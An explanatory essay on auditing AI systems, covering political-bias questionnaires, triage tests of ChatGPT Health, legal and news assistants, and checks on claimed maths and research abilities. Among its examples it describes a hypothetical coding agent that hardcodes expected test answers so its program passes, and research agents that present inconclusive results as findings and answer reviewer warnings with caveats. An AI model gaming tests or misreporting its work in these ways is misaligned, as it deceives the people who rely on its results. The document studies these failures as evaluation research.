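Researchers who gave models political questionnaires often reported that the models leaned left. Many used the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The test has no neutral option, and chatbots often decline to pick one of the four.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed this research in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Most of the studies had used prompts that forced the model to choose one of the test's four answers. The team found that models answered differently when they were not forced to choose, and that their answers also depended on how the prompt forced them and on small changes in the wording of the statements. Their positions changed again when they could respond at length, as they would to a real user, so a political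 compass result describes how a model answers under one set of instructions.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected 24 models' answers to 30 political questions and had 10,007 Americans make 180,126 pairwise comparisons of the answers' slant. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived this slant, and asking the models to be more neutral reduced it.

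This method avoids artificial questionnaires and measures perceived slant, which matters to companies and users. But perceived slant isn't necessarily bias. If the evidence on a factual question favours one party's position, raters may see an accurate answer as slanted and one that treats both sides as equally plausible as fair. The raters were also all American, and people in Denmark or India might place the political centre elsewhere.

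Röttger and other colleagues have since built *IssueBench* (2025), a set of 2.49 million prompts based on real requests for help with writing, covering 212 political issues. They found that leading models had persistent and very similar biases. On the issues where they could compare the models with American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The early questionnaires, though unreliable, may therefore have been right about the general direction of the models' bias in American politics. Neither kind of test predicts how a product will answer once its operator has added instructions on political topics.

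### What a failed test leaves open

People who study animals have faced the same problem for over a century. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, cite the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's principle that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one explains its behaviour. They also mention the primatologist Frans de Waal, who warned against treating a lack of evidence for an ability as evidence that the animal lacks it.

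Elephants, for example, failed to use sticks to reach food, and researchers took this as a sign of limited intelligence. But an elephant has to hold a stick in its trunk, which it also needs for smelling and feeling the food. When researchers gave a young elephant named Kandula a large box, he pushed it under some hanging fruit and climbed on top. The earlier tests had measured the elephants' skill with a tool that doesn't suit them.

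Ullman's sceptical starting point resembles Morgan's rule. Kosinski makes de Waal's point by arguing that no number of white swans can prove that there are no black ones. The two rules are compatible. Failure on the altered stories is good evidence that GPT-3.5 could not track beliefs reliably, but weaker evidence that it could not do so at all. GPT-4's answers about the curtains and the yes-bias about grammar are clearer cases of a test missing an ability, because changing the question revealed it. A user may not care much about the distinction, since an ability that appears only after careful rewording is little help to someone who asks the ordinary question.

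An auditor can build these lessons into a test from the start. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a health chatbot notices when someone is mistaken about a medicine. She writes a new story in which a woman refills an old aspirin bottle with ibuprofen. Her husband, who doesn't know this, takes two tablets and later tells a pharmacist what he took. The psychologist asks the chatbot what he tells the pharmacist. The right answer is "aspirin", but a chatbot that repeats the label would also give that answer. In a second version, the husband watches his wife refill the bottle, so the right answer becomes "ibuprofen".

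She gives both versions to a group of people, in case the story is less clear than she thinks. She also asks the question in several ways, including as an open question, a choice between two drugs (in both orders), and a request for advice on what the pharmacist should check. If the chatbot passes only when it can choose between two drugs, it may be able to identify the mistake but lack the skill that matters more for a health product, noticing the mistake unprompted.

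### Proposals for a behavioural science of AI

Several groups have tried to turn such precautions into a discipline, following the 2019 article *Machine behaviour*. One proposal, "machine psychology", treats language models as participants in psychology experiments. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 workshop of economists, psychologists, computer scientists and others, adds methods from economics. For example, a researcher can have a model divide money in a series of games and work out what goal would best explain its choices. The researcher can then describe the model as if it were pursuing that goal, without claiming that it is.

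Much of the proposal concerns how to measure behaviour. Because a model's outputs vary randomly, researchers should report how many answers they sampled and how those answers were distributed. They should also test many phrasings of each question and publish how much the results change. Testing many phrasings is far easier with a model than with people, who get tired and remember the previous question. A company can update a model between two tests without telling anyone, so researchers should report the date, exact version and full prompts for any finding about a commercial model. Repeating the same tests over time would help detect unannounced changes.

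A single model can take on many roles, and training it on one narrow task can change how it answers unrelated questions. A goal inferred from one set of games may therefore belong to only one of the model's ways of behaving. This problem has no obvious solution yet. People also act differently at work and at home, but psychologists have a much better idea of what makes them switch.

Cherep and colleagues focus on agents, systems that take a series of actions, such as browsing a shop or editing code. Developers usually score an agent by whether it completes its task, but two agents can succeed in different ways. In one example, two agents change a program so that it passes every test. One fixes the underlying fault, while the other writes in the expected answers for the cases the tests check, so its program will fail on new cases.

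Put more formally, two ways of acting, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, can have the same score on a measure of success $M$ but differ in a property $\phi$ that matters, such as robustness:

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

A behavioural test needs a second measure, taken from the agent's actions, that differs whenever $\phi$ does. For the two programming agents, it could be the size and structure of their code changes. The payoffs in the employee game are a real example of the problem. Gemini and GPT-4.1 both earned more after the prompt changed, and only the record of their predictions showed how differently they had achieved this.

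Cherep and colleagues would keep success scores, which work well when success is all that matters. They concede that automated methods for inferring a strategy from a long record of actions may not yet be reliable. Their programming agents are hypothetical, and their best evidence comes from their own earlier experiments, in which they altered the prices, ratings and promotional nudges on shopping pages and watched what agents chose. The agents were far more sensitive to all of these than human shoppers were. A test that checked only whether the agents had bought a suitable product could have missed this sensitivity, which would matter a great deal to a seller who wanted to steer them.

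## Specialists grading the answers of live products

A physician who asks a health chatbot whether a patient needs emergency care can compare its answer with established medical judgment. Lawyers and journalists can likewise check an answer against a statute or the day's news. They have less to defend than a psychologist who tests whether a chatbot understands other minds, who has to defend the claim that the test measures understanding.

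Audits of this kind follow much the same procedure. Specialists write the cases and settle the correct answer to each before they see any output, preferably with several people deciding independently. They enter each case into the product that customers use, in a new conversation so that one case can't influence the next. Graders then mark the answers without knowing which product produced them or what marks their colleagues gave. Hiding the product's identity is hard when each product has its own style of links and headings. Finally, the team reports how often the graders agreed.

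Raw agreement flatters the graders, because two people who chose among four levels at random would still agree about a quarter of the time. Most teams therefore report kappa, which compares the observed agreement, $P_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had 50 clinicians rate the urgency of 112 psychiatric cases on a four-level scale. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63.1 percent of the time. They would have agreed about 26 percent of the time by chance. Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Here it was (0.631 − 0.259)/(1 − 0.259), or 0.50.

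When clinicians disagree this much, a chatbot's score depends on whose answers count as correct. The chatbots recommended too little urgency in 5.5 percent of emergency trials when their answers were graded against the levels the team had set in advance. When the same answers were graded on the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians had rated as emergencies, the figure was 8.1 percent.

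### Sixty cases for ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, physicians and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began typing cases into its website to test its triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

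The team started with 30 scenarios and wrote each in two versions. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, while the other added measurements such as blood tests and heart rate. Three physicians on the team independently assigned each of the 60 vignettes to one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, they accepted two neighbouring levels. The physicians' kappa was 0.90, much higher than the psychiatric raters', but all three worked from the same guidelines, which one of them had compiled.

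The team then varied the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the vignette included a remark such as a friend's reassurance, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This produced 16 conditions and 960 responses. In the prompt, which is printed in the study's supplement, the team told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

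On vignettes with a single correct level of urgency, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93.0 percent of responses when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, and in 76.9 percent when the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours. When the patient could stay at home, it was right in only 35.2 percent. Most of the other responses for these patients advised booking an appointment, and none advised going to the emergency department. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, or 51.6 percent, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Recommending less urgent care than the patient needs is called under-triage, and most of the press coverage was about this error.

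The errors on mild cases are less worrying than they look because many depended on missing information. In one scenario, a 24-year-old has had a sore throat for three days. When the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health always advised staying at home. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses, usually to check for strep. The team counted all 13 as errors because it used the same correct answer with or without the test result.

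### Sixty-four responses from four vignettes

The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, which covered asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The supplement gives the results for each vignette.

| Illness | Information in the message | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|---:|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and measurements | 13 of 16 |
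| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The overall figure is stronger evidence about emergencies in general if the sample is counted as 64 responses rather than as four vignettes.

If the 64 responses were independent, the usual 95 percent interval for the rate would be:

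$$0.516 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.516 \times 0.484}{64}} = 0.516 \pm 0.122$$

That is about 39 to 64 percent. But the responses come in what statisticians call clusters, and those within a cluster are not independent. Sixteen versions of one asthma attack share nearly all of their medical content, so if ChatGPT Health gets one wrong, it will probably get the rest wrong.

To treat the vignettes as the sample, an auditor calculates the error rate for each one (81, 94, 31 and 0 percent) and asks how precisely four such numbers determine an average. Their standard deviation is about 44 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is 44/√4, or 22 points. With only four values, the multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96:

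$$0.516 \pm 3.18 \times 0.219 = 0.516 \pm 0.696$$

The interval runs from −18 to 121 percent, so it rules out no possible rate. The formula is crude for a rate, which has to lie between 0 and 100 percent. Another method is to draw four vignettes at random from the four, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the average, many times over. That gives about 16 to 88 percent, but it tends to understate the uncertainty when there are so few vignettes. By the first calculation, the 64 responses contain about as much information about the average emergency as five independent responses would.

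Clustering matters less when an audit has more cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 28 emergency vignettes, one for each combination of psychiatric problem and risk that they studied. If their 415 emergency trials had been independent, the interval around 5.5 percent would have been roughly 4 to 8 percent. After accounting for repeated vignettes and chatbots, they reported an interval of 1.8 to 15.9 percent. Even this wider interval rules out a rate near half.

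According to the published peer review file, a reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study objected before publication that the emergencies covered only two conditions. The reviewer also objected that 960 prompts don't amount to 960 tests if most of the variations have no effect on the answer.

During the review, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis, and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. The meningitis patient had a headache, a fever and a stiff neck, so the result is somewhat reassuring for someone with similar symptoms. If the team had included these cases in the main set, ChatGPT Health would have under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 emergency responses, or 17 percent.

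The asthma failure matters even without a reliable overall rate. The patient is 36, has wheezed for 12 hours and has used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and blow off carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring. ChatGPT Health's answers often mentioned this sign but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. The team suggests that the product recognises emergencies with classic symptoms but can fail when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. This explanation is plausible but based on two illnesses, and cases of other slowly worsening conditions could test it.

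Barriers to care had no clear effect on the advice, but remarks from friends and relatives did. In vignettes with two acceptable levels, the share of responses that shifted to another level was 3.3 percent without a remark and 13.3 percent with one. Thirty of the 32 responses that shifted after a remark stayed within the acceptable range. Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it describes the product as easily persuaded by such remarks.

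### A crisis banner that comes and goes

ChatGPT Health can show a banner that offers help and links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US telephone service. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each written with and without measurements, which made 14 vignettes. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses, all of them to the same four vignettes.

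In one scenario, a 27-year-old man has thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, and in none when the message also listed normal blood results. The team first suspected that laboratory results suppressed the banner. After a reviewer asked for more cases, the team wrote five more scenarios. In one of these, the banner appeared more often with laboratory results (16 of 16 responses) than without them (7 of 16), which ruled out the team's first explanation.

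Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were inverted relative to clinical risk. The counts show inconsistency more clearly than inversion. By the supplement's classification, the alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had a suicide method in mind and in 23 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 23 came from one scenario. The banner appeared in 2 of 32 responses to patients with passive thoughts, such as a wish not to wake up.

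The inconsistency is still the audit's most reliable finding about the product, because graders can see whether the banner is on the screen without having to interpret anything. If it disappears for even one patient when he adds a normal blood test, that is a fault worth fixing. An auditor who sent the same messages directly to the underlying model would not have seen the banner at all.

### The same cases in other formats

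Few patients ask for a single letter or forbid follow-up questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such instructions matter. ChatGPT Health was not available to the team in Sydney, so they sent cases to general-purpose models instead.

They began with 17 new scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 63.6 percent right under an exam-style prompt based on the original, and 70.1 percent right when the cases came as ordinary messages with no instructions about the form of the answer.

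The team then tested one asthma case, changing only the answer format and running each model 25 times per format. When the models had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times, and Gemini 3 Flash chose it 6 times. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

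In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only this work, the team concluded that the test's format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. They then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, and the overall effect reversed.

For this replication, the team used one version of each vignette, with no remarks from friends and no barriers to care. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. They used a language model to reword each case as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician who had not seen the answers checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that changed the content or the urgency. The table gives the results for all six models together.

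| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers within the acceptable range | Emergency responses under-triaged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

A patient's message with a free-text answer, the combination closest to ordinary use, scored 3.1 points below the original prompt. In the earlier 17-scenario test, ordinary messages scored 6.4 points above the exam-style prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that natural conversation does not generally improve triage, and they have softened the paper's title.

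Some of the reversal probably comes from the scoring. Two language models had to assign each free-text answer to one of the four levels. On the emergency vignettes, every answer they scored as under-triaged told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level between "24 to 48 hours" and "now", and the scoring models chose the less urgent of the two.

Many answers also depended on facts that the patient had not given. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or could not be checked. Across all 60 vignettes, 60 percent of the free-text answers were conditional in this way. A nurse on a phone line might give the same advice and then wait for the reading, but the test ended after one message.

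The asthma result didn't hold for the original asthma vignettes. Given only the symptoms, the six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in none of 12 when they answered a patient-style message in free text. The perfect free-text scores therefore come from a single asthma story. The replication had the same problem as the original audit, in that it collected many responses to very few cases.

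The physicians also disagree about the correct answer for asthma. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay in the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed. The physician who checked a sample of the replication's answers did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. The symptoms-only version makes this harder to settle, because the team removed the worrying measurements but kept the emergency label. One physician's opinion isn't enough to overturn the judgment of three, but it suggests at least some of the 15 errors on that vignette are disputable.

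The replication is stronger evidence about the test than about ChatGPT Health. On the asthma vignette with measurements, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health had chosen it in 3 of 16 responses. The instructions and the forced choice were the same, so they can't explain the difference. The Mount Sinai team recorded that the product was running a version of GPT-5 mini, and a smaller model may have been less capable. The product's own instructions could also be responsible, and auditors with only black-box access can't tell which explanation is correct.

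### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI objected to the original study on similar grounds. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single message.

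Ramaswamy and colleagues reply in their article that their vignettes were complete and clearly written. They argue that if the product misses emergencies under those conditions, it is unlikely to do better with patients who leave out details, as real users did in controlled studies. They told their reviewers, more cautiously, that the direction and size of any difference would need direct testing.

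Each side is more convincing on a different vignette. Follow-up questions could help a patient with ketoacidosis who hasn't mentioned his blood sugar. They would probably help the asthma patient less, because his message already included his oxygen level, lung function and carbon dioxide, and ChatGPT Health still usually told him he could wait. A patient who is told that may also see no reason to continue the conversation.

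Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle much of this. The auditor would write the patient's answers in advance, let the chatbot ask its questions, and grade only the final recommendation. They call it the most important experiment missing from this research, including their own.

Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how many people the failures might affect. Mount Sinai said in its announcement that ChatGPT Health had about 40 million daily users, while OpenAI told Medical Economics that the product was open to only a limited number of people. The larger figure probably counts everyone who asks ChatGPT about health. The journal's editors asked the team for data on actual use, and the team replied that none were available.

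### Legal research tools and the wrong product

Lawyers can check a citation more easily than physicians can agree on how to judge an asthma attack. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, in *Hallucination-Free?* (preprint 2024, journal publication 2025). These tools search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from what they find. LexisNexis had advertised linked citations free of "hallucinations", the usual term for things a model makes up.

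Magesh and colleagues registered their plan in advance and wrote 202 questions. Some were general research questions, some concerned a particular court or a recent change in the law, and some contained a false assumption to test whether the tool would correct it. The team graded each answer and counted it as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. A second person graded a sample of the answers, and the agreement between graders, measured by kappa, was 0.77.

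Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 percent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42 percent accurately and hallucinated on 33 percent. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43 percent, so searching real documents reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. A working link to a real case offers little protection against this kind of error, because the old decision still exists.

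The first version of the paper did not include the Westlaw tool because Thomson Reuters had refused the team's requests for access. The team instead tested another of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters complained that this product draws on practical guides written by its editors, and that lawyers wouldn't use it to research case law. The complaint was reasonable. Ask Practical Law AI had given incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions, as one would expect from a tool without the right sources. Thomson Reuters then provided access to the Westlaw tool, and the team added it to the study. It gave more complete answers than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated about twice as often.

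Thomson Reuters also said its internal tests, based on how customers use the Westlaw tool, showed about 90 percent accuracy. Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues chose questions that were likely to expose faults, and they counted an unsupported citation as a failure even when the answer was correct. A company that tests typical requests and grades more leniently will get a higher score. Outsiders would need the company's questions and grading rules to know how much of the gap comes from the choice of questions and how much from the grading.

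All these results are for products from 2024. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of legal research tools in which three specialist products and ChatGPT scored higher than a group of lawyers. Neither Lexis nor Westlaw took part, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

### News answers

Journalists have run the largest of these audits. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether it separated opinion from fact.

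The graders found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 31 percent of the answers had serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions. Twenty percent had major accuracy problems. For example, some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death in April 2025.

The combined figure is a poor guide to any single assistant because the products differed widely. Journalists found significant problems in 76 percent of Gemini's answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The rates were 37 percent for Copilot, 36 percent for ChatGPT and 30 percent for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 34 percent.

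The 45 percent also covers more than factual errors, since an answer that gets every fact right may still fail on sourcing if it credits a claim to the wrong broadcaster. This standard suits public broadcasters, whose reputation suffers when an assistant attributes something to them that they never reported. They also have an interest in the result, because people who get their news from an assistant may stop visiting the broadcasters' sites. Graders from outside the news business might have weighed the faults differently, though this is no reason to dismiss the grades.

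The questions were closer to ordinary use than the legal ones, because the organisers drew on what audiences ask about the news. But the prompts also included an instruction to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, which few users include. This helped the journalists check how the assistants handled their broadcaster's reporting. The instruction may have made attribution errors more common, or it may have improved accuracy by pointing the assistants to reliable sources.

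The share of answers with significant problems fell to 37 percent, from 51 percent in the BBC's earlier study of February 2025. This suggests some improvement within a few months, although the questions change with the news and the later set may have been easier.

### From graded answers to a rate

To estimate how often a product fails in ordinary use, an auditor needs two kinds of number. One is the failure rate, $r_k$, for each type of case $k$. The other is the share of all use, $w_k$, that consists of that type. The overall rate is:

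$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Grading can supply the failure rate for each type of case, if there are enough different cases of that type. The share of use that each type makes up has to come from usage records, which usually only the company has.

The ChatGPT Health results show how much the overall under-triage rate depends on the share of each type of case. The product under-triaged the patient in 87.5 percent of its asthma responses, 15.6 percent of its ketoacidosis responses and none of its responses to textbook emergencies. If these rates held for all similar patients, which is unrealistic, the same product would have an overall rate of about 10 percent where asthma and ketoacidosis each made up a tenth of emergencies and textbook cases made up the rest. The rate would be about 48 percent where asthma made up half and the other two groups a quarter each.

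Auditors often choose hard cases on purpose to find rare faults. If a fault occurs once in a thousand conversations, a random sample of 200 will probably miss it. A physician who suspects that a chatbot underestimates worsening breathlessness can find out much faster by writing ten cases about it. Her results do not show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use, but she is more likely to find it.

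A specific failure is also easier to act on than a percentage. Ramaswamy and colleagues have published their vignettes and all the responses, so OpenAI can run the asthma cases on each new version. The Mount Sinai team also plans to test later versions, and the product is already changing. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI has announced Health in ChatGPT, a space for medical records.

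However, a better score on the published cases might reflect contamination. To find out whether the product had really improved, physicians would have to write new cases, preferably about illnesses other than asthma, and keep them private until after the test.

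## Specialists checking claims about what models can do

Developers also announce what their models can do, often with one striking example such as a solved mathematical problem. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a template for the usual claim: some AI tools accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision and some success rate. An announcement typically fills in one or two of these blanks. A specialist can fill in the rest by asking whether the problem was new, who chose it, how much human help and computing the system had, who judged the result, and how many other attempts failed.

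Checking whether a problem had already been solved can completely change a claim about what a model did. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed, which makes the result a useful literature search rather than ten new solutions.

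### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for a US law licence, with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, first accepted the score of 298 out of 400 and examined which test takers it was being compared with. The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The figure roughly matches an unofficial chart based on the February exam in Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July.

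| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February test takers in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez estimated that 62 percent of first-time test takers score below GPT-4 and that 31 percent score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 people, 69 therefore pass, and 31 of those score below GPT-4:

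$$\frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} = 0.45$$

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its tables match this calculation. The bottom two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. All four rows can be accurate because they measure different things. Someone who wants to compare GPT-4 with licensed lawyers needs the last row, and "the top 10 percent of test takers" is misleading without the word "February". The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

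Martínez then checked the score itself and reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6 percent of answers correct against the original 75.7. But the score varied with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent right with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5 percent when the prompt included sample questions and answers. That difference would move it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time test takers on that part of the exam.

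GPT-4's essay scores, which make up half the total, are less certain. The graders were lawyers without training in marking the bar exam. They compared the essays with a set of good answers from Maryland whose marks were unpublished, and they didn't report using a formal marking guide.

### Ten problems that nobody had published

Bar exam questions may also have appeared in a model's training data. In *First Proof* (2026), eleven mathematicians tried to avoid this problem by using questions from their own research that they had solved but never put online. In February 2026, they published ten such questions, gave everyone a week to try them, and then released the solutions. They did not grade the answers or control how people produced them.

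This made the results hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, for some problems the company used human judgment to choose the best of a few attempts. Its staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, which *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls a breach of the project's rules.

For the second batch, the organizers ran all the tests themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues report in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). They accepted only publicly available systems and turned down offers to test companies' internal models, according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies during the project and not to show their problems to any AI system that might store them.

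The organizers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university "harnesses", programs that call commercial models and organize their work on a problem. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without further human input. Thirty expert referees then graded the proofs, at least two per proof, without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
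|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Technical faults lost ProofCouncil one problem and corrupted some of Momus's runs. If the first two columns count as passes, 17 of the 39 proofs passed. Between them, the systems solved seven problems, but no single system solved more than six. ProofCouncil solved one more problem than ChatGPT alone and cost 27 times as much.

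A proof could pass even if a journal would not have accepted it. The organizers ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof had to be ranked "minor revisions" or better, however bad its citations. One problem was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of them even kept his labels without citing him.

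Some of the failures were hard to spot. Given a problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. In another proof, about a heat equation with random disturbances, ChatGPT cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere". The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding that error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a new approach that impressed the referees. The mathematicians who posed the problem had needed four or five weeks to solve it.

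The organizers released the solutions to a third batch on 14 October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which describes a different system, gives the official scores. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. An entry based on Claude Opus 5.5 solved three and declined to answer five, while a system using an open-weight model solved none. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had passed five in June. The rise from five to seven is only a rough sign of progress, because the problems were different and three of the October systems could search the web.

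### FrontierMath

The research organization Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult math problems. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. Testing each new model therefore takes little work, but a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to a large part of the problems and solutions. Some mathematicians who wrote problems learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and Epoch kept some problems back for its own tests. First Proof also accepts money from OpenAI and Anthropic, and uses it to help pay for problems and referees but not for the editorial board. More importantly, neither company received First Proof's problems and solutions before the test.

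The answers also needed checking. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra has since solved all but one of the 43 corrected problems in the hardest tier. It scored seven out of ten on First Proof's third batch, which suggests that models can still improve at writing proofs that satisfy a referee.

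### Research judged by the people who did it first

Both tests give the system a well-defined problem, but researchers also have to decide what to try and what would count as evidence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these skills with a method they called shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the paper it wrote as conference reviewers would.

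The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, and they presented inconclusive negative results as real findings. Automated reviewers warned them about many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar results.

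Researchers who wrote the original paper on a question are unusually well qualified to judge a model's work on it, because they have spent months on the same question. Ordinary conference review is much less reliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

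However, the original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to estimate a general success rate. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models.

### An enzyme system with two claimants

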